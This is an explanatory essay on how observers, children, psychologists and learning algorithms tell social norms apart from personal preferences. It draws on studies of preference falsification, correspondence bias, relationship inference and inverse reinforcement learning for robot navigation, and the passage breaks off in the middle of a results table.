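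Most men and women in the café town might have no objection to women on the terrace, while each thinks the others would be shocked. Berta's norm cost would then be as high as if they really were shocked, and her bookings would be the same. An assistant that knew both her +3 and her 6 would still not know that telling the townspeople what the others really think might be enough to lower the 6.

### How dissent stays hidden

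A mistaken belief about what others think can last only if people keep their own views to themselves or misrepresent them. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived public pressure. A woman who likes the terrace but never mentions it is censoring herself, whereas she would be falsifying her preference if she told her neighbours that she can't stand the place.

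In work from the late 1980s and a 1995 book, Kuran argued that people deciding what to say in public weigh the discomfort of lying about what they want against the harm that telling the truth would do to their reputation. The discomfort grows with the distance between the lie and the truth. The harm depends on how many people are on the other side, because the people in each camp reward those who support it and punish those who oppose it. Everyone therefore has a threshold, the amount of visible support for their view at which they would say what they think.

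Suppose ten women in the town all like the terrace. The boldest will sit outside if she sees one other person there, the next if she sees two, and so on up to the most timid, who needs to see ten. The terrace is empty, so they all stay inside. Then a tourist takes a table. The boldest woman joins him, which makes two people outside, so the second woman comes out too, and the rest follow one by one. If the boldest woman needed to see two people instead of one, none of the women would join the tourist, and the rule would survive.

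Before the tourist arrived, the two towns had identical booking records, and the women in them had almost identical tastes and thresholds. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. One example was the 1989 collapse of eastern Europe's communist governments, which many citizens had supported in public but disliked in private. He thought such surprises would continue because people hide the information needed to foresee them.

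Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, study this problem in a laboratory game where players gain both from acting on their own preference and from agreeing with others. The players' preferences change over time, and after the majority had shifted, some members of the new majority kept acting against their own preference. In *Living a Lie*, an earlier version of the same work, Duffy and Lafky (2018) attribute this to the members of the new majority not knowing that they were the majority.

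Preference falsification also makes it less reliable for the assistant to ask people what they want. If Berta thinks her answer might get back to her mother-in-law, she will say the terrace is too hot. Her words and her bookings then both support the wrong conclusion. Kuran thinks secret ballots partly help with this problem, but only partly, because voters choose between candidates and packages of policies rather than single rules.

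### Why people enforce rules they dislike

Fear of the neighbours can explain why Berta stays indoors, but it is harder to explain why she might criticise another woman for sitting outside. An observer who heard this would have some reason to think that she supports the rule, because people usually press others to do what they want done.

Centola and colleagues propose that people who obey for the sake of approval worry about looking insincere. Genuine supporters of a norm despise those who only go along with it, and people tend to overestimate how easily others can tell what they really think. Criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way to appear sincere. In the witch trials the paper uses as an example, accused people could prove their confessions were sincere by naming others.

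To find out whether this motive could keep a norm going, the researchers built a computer simulation with 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Nearly all of them privately oppose the norm. Opponent $i$ has a strength of conviction $s_i$, which varies evenly between 0 and 0.38. Write $E_j = 1$ if neighbour $j$ is pressing others to obey, $-1$ if the neighbour is pressing them to disobey, and 0 if the neighbour is doing neither. The opponent obeys when

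$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} E_j > s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of neighbours. Pressing others to obey takes extra effort $K$, set at 0.125, so the opponent does that as well when the left-hand side exceeds $s_i + K$. These rules produce the following shares:

| Neighbours pressing for obedience (net) | Opponents who obey | Opponents who also press others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | 66% | 33% |
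| 3 of 8 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 of 8 | 100% | 99% |

A few true believers obey the norm regardless of social pressure. They press others to obey only when enough of their neighbours are breaking it, which means at least two if they have eight neighbours.

At the start, everyone acts on their private view and no one pressures anyone else. If three true believers live side by side, the opponents next to all three face pressure from three of their eight neighbours, and about two-thirds of opponents in that position will obey the norm and start pressuring others. This increases the pressure on the next ring of neighbours, and the norm spreads across the grid. Five true believers living close together were enough to make nearly all of the 995 opponents comply. In the run the paper describes in detail, everyone was eventually enforcing the norm except the true believers, who had stopped because there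 was no disobedience left to correct.

In this population, a learner that took enforcement as proof of support would count only opponents as supporters, and the real supporters would all be among the agents doing nothing.

Centola and colleagues found that the norm failed to spread if the five true believers lived far apart or if every agent could observe the whole population, because the pressure on any single opponent was then too weak to start the process. It also failed to spread when they replaced more than about a tenth of the local ties with random long-distance ones. They conclude that unpopular norms depend on people having an unrepresentative sample of what others think.

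They also let opponents come to support the norm after enforcing it for long enough. The norm then collapsed, even though more people supported it. The converts no longer had any insincerity to hide, so they stopped pressing their neighbours, and the remaining opponents were free to disobey. In this model, a drop in enforcement can therefore mean that private support has grown.

These results all follow from assumptions the researchers chose, and they describe the simulation as a thought experiment. They also cite a study that points against one of their conclusions. In the vegetarian housing cooperatives it examined, local ties made people better at judging support for the rules, because friends told each other about the meat they had eaten.

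The main psychological assumption has some experimental support. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) describes a wine tasting in which participants had to decide whether to go along with a group's verdict that they had reason to doubt. When they later judged one another, those who had gone along because of social pressure publicly criticised a participant who had disagreed. The same happened in a second study, where the group evaluated an academic text. A third study found that enforcing a norm does make a person look like a genuine supporter. Participants had no long-term stake in these groups, so the experiments show that the motive to look sincere exists, but not how much of the enforcement in a real town comes from it.

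*Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2019) points to evidence that audiences are often sensitive to the possibility that someone is enforcing a norm to hide their own deviance. If human observers can discount enforcement for this reason, a learner could in principle do the same, but its model would have to allow for more than one possible cause of enforcement.

### What a single norm cost can represent

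The norm cost $c$ models incentives better than it models other reasons for compliance. A fine or a boycott lowers the value of an action by roughly the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it, and $c$ can stand for that product. When the chance changes, $c$ has to change too, as it does when the onlookers leave the café.

The choice formula can represent social expectations with a constant $c$ only if those expectations don't change. In the traffic-light task, 35% of people waited when hardly anyone disapproved of going early, and 56% waited when nearly everyone did. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula can express this shift as a rise in $c$ of about 0.85. Raising the chance of losing the money from 10% to 90% raises $c$ by about 0.8. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different participants and average over people who behave very differently. But they suggest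 that a change in what people believe about one another can matter as much as a serious threat. A constant $c$ leaves this out, so it would predict that a woman on the terrace has no effect on the next woman's choice, even though the tourist's arrival might empty the café's indoor tables.

To model respect for rules, the assistant needs a penalty that stays the same whether or not anyone is watching, but disappears or applies to something else when the rule changes. It can represent this with one number per person if it knows which rule the number belongs to. A single number for the whole town wouldn't work, because the average would fall between the people who always obey and those who never do.

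A norm cost misrepresents concern for others more than any other motive. Some people waited at the light so that the Red Cross would keep its dollar. The formula can fit their behaviour with a larger $c$, but $c$ is supposed to measure what keeps people from getting what they want, and these people wanted the charity to have the money. Similarly, a woman might keep off the terrace because a sick neighbour sleeps above it. An assistant that attributed her restraint to social pressure might try to relieve that pressure, perhaps by booking her a corner of the terrace that nobody can see, but she would be no happier there because the neighbour could still hear her.

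The cost $c$ applies only to sitting outside, so it can't explain why Berta scolds others. If the assistant has no other explanation for the scolding, it will conclude that she supports the rule. To allow for the possibility that she scolds to protect herself, the assistant needs a second cost, for keeping quiet while others complain.

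## How do people tell a norm from a desire when they watch others?

A visitor who spends a sunny afternoon on the town square watches the whole crowd, while the assistant studies one customer at a time. The visitor can't read Berta's mind any better than the assistant can, but she sees ten women arrive, one after another, and all of them go indoors.

When people whose tastes should differ all do the same thing, they probably share a reason for it. Ten women who each sit indoors once are therefore much stronger evidence of a rule against women sitting outside than one woman who sits indoors ten times. Suppose half of all women like terraces (+3) and half dislike them (−3), and compare a town with no rule to one where breaking the rule carries a penalty of 6. If one woman sits indoors ten times, that behavior is about 2.6 times as probable in the town with the rule, because a woman who dislikes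 terraces would usually sit indoors in either town. If ten different women each sit indoors once, the result is about 800 times as probable in the town with the rule, because without it about half of them would have sat outside.

The women may all be indoors because of a freezing wind, so the visitor also has to check the weather. The calculation works only because she expects tastes to vary. If she already believed that nearly all women dislike terraces, she would learn very little from seeing ten of them indoors.

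### The actor and the judge

Tan and Ong studied how people reason about norms using a setup with two people, an actor and a judge. The actor can comply with a possible norm or not, and a judge who sees the actor break it can object or say nothing. Each also has a personal desire. The actor may want to do what the norm requires anyway, and the judge may object only because he likes a tidy restaurant. Both compliance and objection can therefore come from either a norm or a personal desire.

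They wrote down three causal models that an ordinary observer might have in mind:

- In the Desire Mediation model, a norm changes what people do only by changing what they want. Tan and Ong compare this to David Hume's view that only desires move people to act.
- In the Joint Effect model, a norm changes what people do and leaves their wants alone, as with Berta, who likes the terrace as much as ever and stays inside. This is close to Immanuel Kant's distinction between desire and duty.
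- In the Fully Connected model, a norm changes people's wants and also acts on their behaviour directly.

They then recruited 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk to read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey is watching, though Bailey hasn't noticed, and can ask Bailey to return the tray. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled paper in the street and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

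For each story, about three-quarters of the participants judged how likely the norm was to exist, how likely Bailey was to want to return the tray with and without the norm, and how likely Bailey was to return it in each case. The remaining fifty or so imagined seeing Bailey return or leave the tray, and Casey speak up or stay silent, and then judged how likely the norm was and what each person wanted. Tan and Ong put the first group's ratings into each model, used Bayes' rule to calculate the inferences they implied, and compared these with the second group's judgments.

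Participants combined evidence from both characters. They thought a tray-return norm was less likely when Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey then objected. They did the same with Avery and Darcy.

The ingredient ratings supported the Fully Connected model. Participants who imagined that the norm existed thought the actor was more likely to want to comply, which contradicts the Joint Effect model. When they imagined that the actor's desire was fixed, they still thought the norm made compliance more likely, which contradicts Desire Mediation. But the results for the inferences themselves were less consistent. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with those inferences.

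| Model | Returning trays | Not littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint Effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire Mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, no norms | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only, no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the tray story, the best-fitting models were the two that the ratings had contradicted. Tan and Ong call this result hard to interpret and suspect that participants' ratings varied too much to separate the models. Each correlation is also calculated from only a few averages, so a gap of 0.007 between two models means little.

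The littering story separated the models better, probably because a prohibition usually opposes what someone wants to do. In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a no-littering norm exists. She believes that 30% of people want to litter where the norm exists, and 50% where it doesn't. People who want to litter do so 80% of the time, and the others 10%. Under Desire Mediation, the 80% and 10% rates hold with or without the norm, so seeing Avery litter lowers her estimate that the norm exists from 50% to 41%. Under the Fully Connected model, the norm also restrains people directly. If it halves both rates, to 40% and 5%, seeing Avery litter lowers her estimate to 26%. In the experiment, after someone broke the norm, Desire Mediation gave it a higher probability than participants did, and the Fully Connected model came closer to their judgments.

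Averaged over both stories, the Fully Connected model did best, at 0.939, against 0.931 for Joint Effect and 0.905 for Desire Mediation. Those margins are slim, and the ingredient ratings are stronger evidence for the model. If the model describes how people think, knowing about a rule doesn't fully protect an observer from the assistant's mistake. Someone who learns of the terrace rule would still conclude that the women of the town are less keen on the terrace than women elsewhere. That may be true of women who have internalised the rule, but it is wrong about Berta. The experiment can't show how large this effect is, because "wanting to return the tray" can mean wanting to avoid a scene as well as liking the walk.

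The study has other limits. Tan and Ong chose norms that Americans know, and many participants were sure the norm existed before anyone in the story acted. Seeing someone comply could hardly make them surer, so the experiment was much better at detecting a loss of confidence than a gain. Tan and Ong suggest repeating it in a setting so unfamiliar that participants would have no idea what to expect. Because the experiment had only one actor and one judge, it also couldn't test inference from a crowd, though researchers have since built algorithms that infer many norms at once in simulated societies. The questions also named the norm and asked how likely it was, whereas the visitor on the square would first have to think of the possibility that the town keeps women off the terrace.

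### Rules that nobody made

Small children readily consider that an action might follow a social norm. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) showed 48 three-year-olds an adult who pulled odd objects out of a rubbish bag, laughed in surprise and did something pointless with them, such as hooking a piece of bark with a branch and dragging it towards herself. Then a puppet named Max, who had been asleep, moved the same bark with the same branch in a different way. The researchers counted how many times in four such trials a child objected, for example by telling Max that he was doing it wrong, showing him the adult's way or reporting him to the experimenter.

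Some children saw the adult catch their eye and say "Look!" before she acted. Others saw a stranger at the next table do the same thing on purpose without paying them any attention, and a third group saw her do it by accident and say "Oops!" On average, children objected 0.94 times after the demonstration, 0.81 times after the stranger's deliberate action and 0.19 times after the accident. In an earlier experiment with another 48 children, the adult took the objects from her own bag. Those children objected more often in all three conditions (1.56, 1.13 and 0.38 times), but the order was the same. The movement was the same each time, so the children were responding to whether the adult had meant to do it.

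Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". The label is a little strong, since the children objected in about one trial in five after the stranger's deliberate action with the rubbish. The researchers think some children were too shy to speak up, and they point out that rates in similar studies are sometimes no higher when an adult states the rule outright. They also defined protest broadly, counting a child who said "Like this!" while showing Max the adult's way. Such a child may think there is a correct way to play without thinking Max has done anything bad.

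Still, these children made the reverse of the assistant's error by treating one person's whim as a rule for everybody. Schmidt and colleagues expect children to do this when an action is deliberate but arbitrary and seems to serve no purpose beyond itself, not with every action they see. This suggests that observers may suspect a norm when an action, such as dragging bark across a table with a branch, is hard to explain by anything a sensible person could want. Adults may reason similarly. Tan and Ong remark that when we see someone picking up litter from a pavement, we are more inclined to attribute it to a sense of obligation than to a love of picking up litter.

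The terrace rule gives an observer no such prompt, because sitting indoors with a coffee is an ordinary thing to want and needs no rule to explain it.

Children can also treat norms and preferences differently when someone tells them which is which. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021), 104 children aged three and a half chose items for a tea party. Someone then recommended different items, either as what people conventionally use or as what the speaker liked. The children gave up their own choice more often when the recommendation was a convention. They did so even when the speaker was another child, so deference to adults can't be the whole explanation.

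An interest in conformity may begin in infancy. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds as they watched a group respond to one of its members. The infants' pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when the group shunned someone who had behaved like everyone else or welcomed someone who hadn't. This doesn't show whether infants think anyone *ought* to conform, but it suggests that they expect approval to follow from conformity. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) found that children who spent a short time in an unfamiliar social setting worked out its norms of helping and sharing and adjusted their behaviour to fit.

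### The assigned essay

Adults have far more experience with rules, but they often lean toward explaining behavior by personal preference. In the 1960s, the social psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris studied what people conclude about someone's private opinion when they know he had no choice about what to say.

In the clearest of the three experiments in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), Duke University students read what they took to be a college debater's opening statement on Fidel Castro's Cuba. The researchers told some students that the debater had picked his own side and others that the team's adviser had assigned it. The students then estimated the debater's true opinion by answering ten questions as they thought he would, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The students' own opinions averaged about 32 on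 the same scale.

| | Speech for Castro | Speech against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Debater chose his side | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| Adviser assigned his side | 41.3 | 23.7 |

The two scores in the bottom row are nearly 18 points apart, about half the gap between the scores of the two debaters who had chosen for themselves. They would be about the same if the students had treated the assignment as a full explanation of the speech. The students rated the assigned debater's freedom of choice as very low, so they had understood the instructions. Some of them had just written a speech for an assigned side themselves, but this made no systematic difference.

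Psychologists later named this tendency the correspondence bias, in which people infer a matching trait or attitude from behaviour even when they know that circumstances constrained it. The assigned side corresponds to the terrace rule. The students' error was milder than the assistant's because they allowed for the assignment, though apparently not by enough.

Individual estimates also varied widely around the average. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used an exam answer instead of a debate speech, the variance of students' estimates was about ten times as large for the assigned pro-Castro essay as for any other. Some students evidently took the essay at face value, while others almost ignored it.

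Jones and Harris considered whether their students had reason to treat a speech as evidence of the speaker's beliefs, since a debater who can produce good arguments for Castro has perhaps spent time with people who believe them. To weaken that clue, they ran a third experiment with tape-recorded speeches for or against racial segregation. Listeners heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of arguments before he began. The side the speaker argued still strongly affected what listeners thought he believed, even when the experimenter had assigned it.

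The correspondence bias has held up better than many findings in psychology. *Many labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 published psychology studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, and about half of its 125 samples took part in each study. Only 15 of the 28 studies produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the correspondence bias replicated reliably across laboratories, and *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists the project's version of an essay study as a success. Rick Klein, one of the project's leaders, said that the variety of samples had made surprisingly little difference to the findings in general. Not everyone accepts this for the correspondence bias. Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama call cultural differences in the bias "systematic and multifaceted" in the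 title of a commentary listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report*.

People do infer a writer's opinion from an assigned essay, but this may not be an error. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that psychologists judged their participants by the wrong standard. Treating an assigned essay as no evidence of the writer's opinion makes sense only if everyone given the assignment carries it out. They cite a 1980 experiment in which fewer than 70% of students agreed to write in favour of a controversial school policy when the experimenter told them to. If opponents of a policy refuse more often than supporters, the people who write the essay are more likely than average to support the policy.

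Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of students favour the policy, and that 95% of those students would write the essay on request, compared with 58% of the rest. Overall, 69% would comply. By Bayes' rule, a student who wrote the essay has a 41% chance of favouring the policy, so the reader should raise her estimate from 30% to 41%, and doing so is not a bias.

Walker and colleagues put this in a formula. If $a$ is the probability that someone takes an action, $s$ is the push from the situation and $d$ is the push from the person's own disposition, then

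$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = s + d$$

This is the café formula with different letters, with $r$ for $d$ and $-c$ for $s$. Their example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while an attendant watches. If 73% of visitors would give without the attendant and 92% give when she is watching, then $d$ is 1 and $s$ is about 1.5. The two causes play the same role in the formula, so an unbiased observer who knew the visitor's disposition should still allow for some pressure from the situation. In a 1982 experiment, George Quattrone found that people do make this allowance, which is hard to explain if they simply neglect situations.

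How far this justifies the students' conclusions depends on what they believed about assignments. In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro study and also asked readers how likely a supporter or an opponent would be to write the essay in each situation. Readers' conclusions about the writer followed from their own estimates. Their reasoning was therefore sound, but a person can reason well from a poor estimate of how hard it is to refuse a teacher. Someone who underestimates the pressure on Berta will misjudge her tastes even when applying Bayes' rule correctly.

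People's inferences also depend on what they believe is common. *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts* (Forsyth, 2004) lists intuitive estimates of how widespread an attitude is among the processes that may sustain the effect. In the café town, the rule distorts those estimates. A man who has always seen women drink their coffee indoors may well believe that most women dislike terraces. He then learns nothing new from seeing one more woman indoors and has no reason to suspect a rule, while the visitor noticed the ten women because she came from somewhere else.

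### Sharing a burrito

Jones and Harris could describe the pressure on their debater in a sentence. Outside the laboratory, the pressure often depends on people's relationships to one another, and observers have to infer how strong it is. For example, sharing a burrito by taking turns biting it is more remarkable for two colleagues than for a married couple.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add this to the standard model. They treat the relationship as part of the environment, much as a wall is, and give each shared action a cost in discomfort as well as effort. In their formula, the value of an action $a$ to a pair of people is

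$$U(a) = w_v\, d\, g(a) - w_e\, \text{effort}(a) - w_d\, \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Here $d$ is how much the two people want the outcome, and $g(a)$ is how far the action would achieve it. $\text{risk}(a)$ is how much the action exposes them to each other, for instance by mixing their saliva. $I$ is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the closest. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how fast intimacy reduces discomfort, and the three weights $w$ set how much each part counts. The usual softmax rule turns values into choices. The last term behaves like a norm cost $c$ that varies with the relationship.

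With the café's numbers, one can see what this does to an inference about taste. Let the burrito be worth +3 to a pair who like it and −3 to a pair who don't, and let walking away be worth 0. Set the discomfort of biting the same burrito at 0 for a couple, 3 for friendly colleagues and 6 for new acquaintances, and leave out effort. An observer who starts with even odds should reach these:

| | If they share it | If they walk away |
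|---|---|---|
| Couple | 20 to 1 that they like it | 20 to 1 that they don't |
| Friendly colleagues | 200 to 1 that they like it | 2 to 1 that they don't |
| New acquaintances | 380 to 1 that they like it | about even |

Sharing is stronger evidence about appetite when the relationship is formal, and declining is much weaker evidence. An observer whose model lacks the discomfort term would apply the couple's row to everybody and conclude that the new acquaintances dislike burritos.

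Real observers did make these adjustments. Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments, with plans recorded in advance, on a total of 1,554 American adults. Participants read short stories in which two people shared something riskily, found a safer way to share it (such as cutting a burrito with a knife) or didn't share at all. In the first two experiments, the stories described the relationship, and participants judged how much the pair wanted the food before and after learning what they did. Participants took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and not sharing as stronger evidence of indifference when it was close.

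In two more experiments, the stories made clear how much the pair wanted the food, and participants judged the relationship instead. Biting the same burrito suggested intimacy, but less so if the two were starving or the nearest knife was far away, since hunger or distance then explained some of the choice. The last two experiments used other kinds of exposure instead of food, such as sharing a sleeping bag, comparing salaries or handing over an unlocked phone.

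Any such inference depends on what else the pair could have done. Experimenters usually list the options by hand. Chen and colleagues had a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, propose a few plausible alternatives for each story and score them for risk, effort and how well they met the pair's goal. A separate probabilistic model then made the inference.

The full model's predictions correlated with participants' average changes of mind at 0.991 for judgements of desire, 0.987 for judgements of the relationship and 0.988 for the non-food stories. Noise in people's answers limited the possible correlation to about 0.997 in each case. A version without discomfort predicted nearly the same desire whatever the relationship, and a version with only discomfort couldn't account for hunger or distance. When the researchers fitted the weights on the food stories and applied them unchanged to the non-food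 stories, the correlation was still 0.977. This is a better test than the fit within each experiment, because a model that captured only people's views on sharing saliva would have predicted their judgements about other topics, such as salaries, poorly.

Some of the model's success comes from an adjustment the researchers made after seeing the data. The adjustment gives more weight to certain unchosen actions when a choice is surprising, and it affects judgements of the relationship and the physical setting but not of desire. The participants and the language model were also both shaped by American manners. Chen and colleagues expect that in other cultures people would count different actions as risky, while closeness would still make risky actions more comfortable.

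For the café, a more serious limitation is that the model treats the two people as one planner with shared desires. The paper acknowledges that separating their beliefs may matter when someone takes part reluctantly or without consent. If Berta's husband prefers to sit inside and she goes along with him, the model has a single $d$ for the couple, so it cannot represent that she would rather be in the sun.

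Discomfort may also be too broad a category. Chen and colleagues leave open whether it comes from fear of infection, a sense of threat or worry about reputation. Someone who won't drink from a colleague's cup may find it disgusting, or may not mind sharing but think it is socially unacceptable. The first is closer to an intrinsic preference and the second to a norm cost, but both go into the same term.

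The stories also always told participants one of the two things that the assistant doesn't know. Participants who judged desire knew the relationship, and those who judged the relationship knew the desire. No experiment asked them to infer both from the same action, as an observer would have to do on seeing Berta walk past the terrace without knowing what she likes or what the town expects of her.

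## What does a robot learn when social behaviour is fitted as a reward?

A robot that takes the quickest way down a corridor may avoid hitting anyone but still cut between two people who are talking. In social navigation, the robot follows the manners of the people around it even when that takes more time and energy. An engineer could write those manners into a reward function by hand, but *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) points out that this requires unproven assumptions about what is social. A common alternative is to record how people walk and fit a reward to the recordings with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

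Such a robot only needs to move as people in the building expect. It doesn't have to find out what anyone likes, as the café assistant does, so a reward that mixes up people's tastes and their rules may do no harm.

### A wheelchair in a corridor

Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially compliant mobile robot navigation via inverse reinforcement learning*, used the method to steer a robotic wheelchair. They describe an encounter by the paths $x$ of everyone in it, the robot included, and measure features of those paths: how long people take to arrive, how fast they go, how sharply they speed up or turn, and how close they come to one another and to the walls. The probability of a set of paths falls exponentially with its cost:

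$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$, $\theta_i$ is its weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the softmax rule again, with costs instead of values. The software starts with a guess at the weights, generates the paths they imply and compares these with the recordings. If the simulated walkers come closer to one another than the real ones did, it raises the weight on closeness. It stops when the average feature values match.

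A second set of weights covers choices between kinds of path, such as passing someone on the left or on the right. One feature records which side people pass each other on, and another counts how often someone walks through a group. If the side is the only feature that matters and people pass on the right in 95.3% of meetings, the fitted penalty for passing on the left is 3, by the same arithmetic as in the café example.

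The recordings covered an hour of four people in a test room, who memorised newspaper articles at numbered spots and changed places at a signal, and 12 minutes of other pedestrians walking through a hotel entrance. The fitted model predicted unseen paths from both sets better than three rival methods. Ten people then watched 40 animations each and judged whether real walkers had produced them. They judged 79% of the real paths to be human, 68% of the fitted model's, and 35% of those from an older model that treats walkers as if forces pushed and pulled them.

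The wheelchair passed two pedestrians walking side by side and blocking a hallway, because it predicted that they would make room. When a pedestrian insisted on the side the wheelchair had planned to use, it gave way. In a simulation with recorded pedestrians, a conventional path planner that kept a safe distance from people had to stop in 60% of time steps. The fitted model never had to stop, and on average it came no closer than 0.34 metres to pedestrians.

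These tests measure how well the robot moves among people and how closely its movement resembles theirs. They can't show why the people moved as they did, and Kretzschmar and colleagues did not set out to learn that.

### What the weight on closeness contains

A woman walks in a wide curve around a stranger. She may dislike being near strangers, or she may think he would dislike having her near. People in that building may consider it rude to brush past someone, or she may expect him to glare if she does. Each reason makes passing close to him less attractive to her, and all of them attach to the same feature, so the fitted weight is their sum. The fitted weight for passing on a particular side combines reasons in the same way. Kretzschmar and colleagues describe what the model learns about passing sides as "cultural preferences", which could equally mean habits, rules or likings.

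The model also does not represent what any one person wants. Its features add up everybody's travel time and discomfort, because the researchers assume that people move so that all of them can reach their targets as comfortably as possible. If stepping aside delays a porter by one second and saves a doctor three, the total falls, and the model predicts that the porter will step aside. Either kindness or fear of the doctor would produce this behaviour. The model adds an obeyed rule to a penalty that it assigns to everyone present, rather than recording it as the porter's personal dislike. Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in an evacuation, where people look after themselves, but think it reasonable for an ordinary office.

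The mixture matters once a robot enters the corridor, because the recordings show only how people behave around other people. A woman who keeps her distance from strangers for fear of reproach has no such reason to keep away from a robot, but she may have others, such as not trusting its brakes. The distance people keep from one another is therefore an uncertain guide to the distance they want from a robot. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) had participants push on a robot's force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to pass them, then fitted the reward to those pushes. This is still IRL, but it uses people's corrections of the robot, which are more direct evidence than their conduct around one another.

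Roboticists still use the method, often with a neural network in place of the list of weights. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, fitted such a network to a large public set of pedestrian recordings, and *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) belongs to the same line of work. A network can capture subtler manners than a weighted sum, but it makes the mixture harder to inspect because no single number represents which side people pass on.

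### Writing the rules down

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, call IRL an implicit way to learn norms, because the robot learns to behave as the norms require without learning a statement of them. An explicit learner stores the norm itself, such as "pay before leaving". It can cite the norm when asked for a reason and represent a conflict between two norms, whereas a reward function only produces a choice.

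Their own explicit learner works from observation alone. It watches agents that it presumes to be obeying the norms, and it applies these steps to each situation:

1. It records the first action it sees there as obligatory.
2. If it later sees a different action in the same situation, it records both as permitted and neither as obligatory.
3. It treats every action that it has never seen there as forbidden, unless someone instructs it otherwise.
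4. It then learns its own task by ordinary trial and error, choosing only among the actions that remain.

Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket that checks for 12 kinds of violation, including shoplifting, collisions and standing too close to another shopper. The demonstrators, also simulated, each earned 1,000 points for reaching the shopping baskets and lost one point for each step before that and 50 for each violation. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had something to learn. Constrained to those actions, it reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its training, while an unconstrained learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. A standard IRL program took about 50 hours on the same small task. It recovered the reward for arriving and the penalty for each step, but nothing that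 Scheutz and Little considered useful for learning norms.

A second procedure infers broader principles by comparing two complete shopping trips. It finds the places both shoppers visited and checks what changed between one shared place and the next. If neither shopper had a basket before a certain spot and both had one afterwards, it infers that a shopper must at some point have a basket. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave.

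Paying is a norm, but leaving with food is the shoppers' goal, and the procedure gives both the same status. None of the 12 monitored norms dictates which way to cross an empty floor, yet the learner recorded a compulsory direction for most squares. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparently obligatory action may simply be the best one. Because the learner records no preferences, it cannot mistake compliance with a rule for a preference. Instead, it mistakes preferences for rules, as the three-year-olds did with the piece of bark.

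In a town where the women just dislike terraces, it would wrongly infer that the terrace is forbidden to them. In Berta's town it would correctly infer the same rule, but would record the terrace as permitted once she sat outside, because it registers whether an action occurs and not how often. Berta sits outside on 4.7% of her visits, so the rule would more likely than not be gone from its records after 15 visits.

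The method also depends on well-behaved demonstrators. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) criticises IRL on this point with the example of a shopper who can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the shopper, and getting caught costs the equivalent of $100. Stealing is the better choice whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%, and a machine that learns from such shoppers will learn to steal. Scheutz and Little's learner would have the same problem, since it would record leaving without paying as an obligation.

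### Goals and norms on one list

When norms conflict, a person's choice is evidence of which one matters more to her. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses this to infer how much weight an agent gives each norm from its behaviour. An engineer supplies the list of possible norms in a formal language that can express "always", "never" and "until". The method builds on a planner for conflicting norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz tested on a simulated vacuum cleaner in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018).

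The penalty for breaking a norm is roughly the number of moments one would have to delete from the record for the norm to have held throughout, with later moments counting for less. An agent's total penalty is the weighted sum of the penalties for all its norms. The program assumes softmax choice and adjusts the weights until the predicted behaviour is as close as possible to the observed behaviour.

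In the test, an agent moved around a grid of nine cells, and one move in five went in the wrong direction. The agent had two goals, to stay in the top-left "good cell" and to avoid the "bad cell" directly below it. It started in the cell below the bad cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz encoded both goals as norms ("always be in the good cell" and "never be in the bad cell") and added the two opposite norms as distractions.

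| True weights: seek good, avoid bad | What the agent did | Recovered weights: seek good, avoid bad | Recovered weight: avoid good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | Went straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
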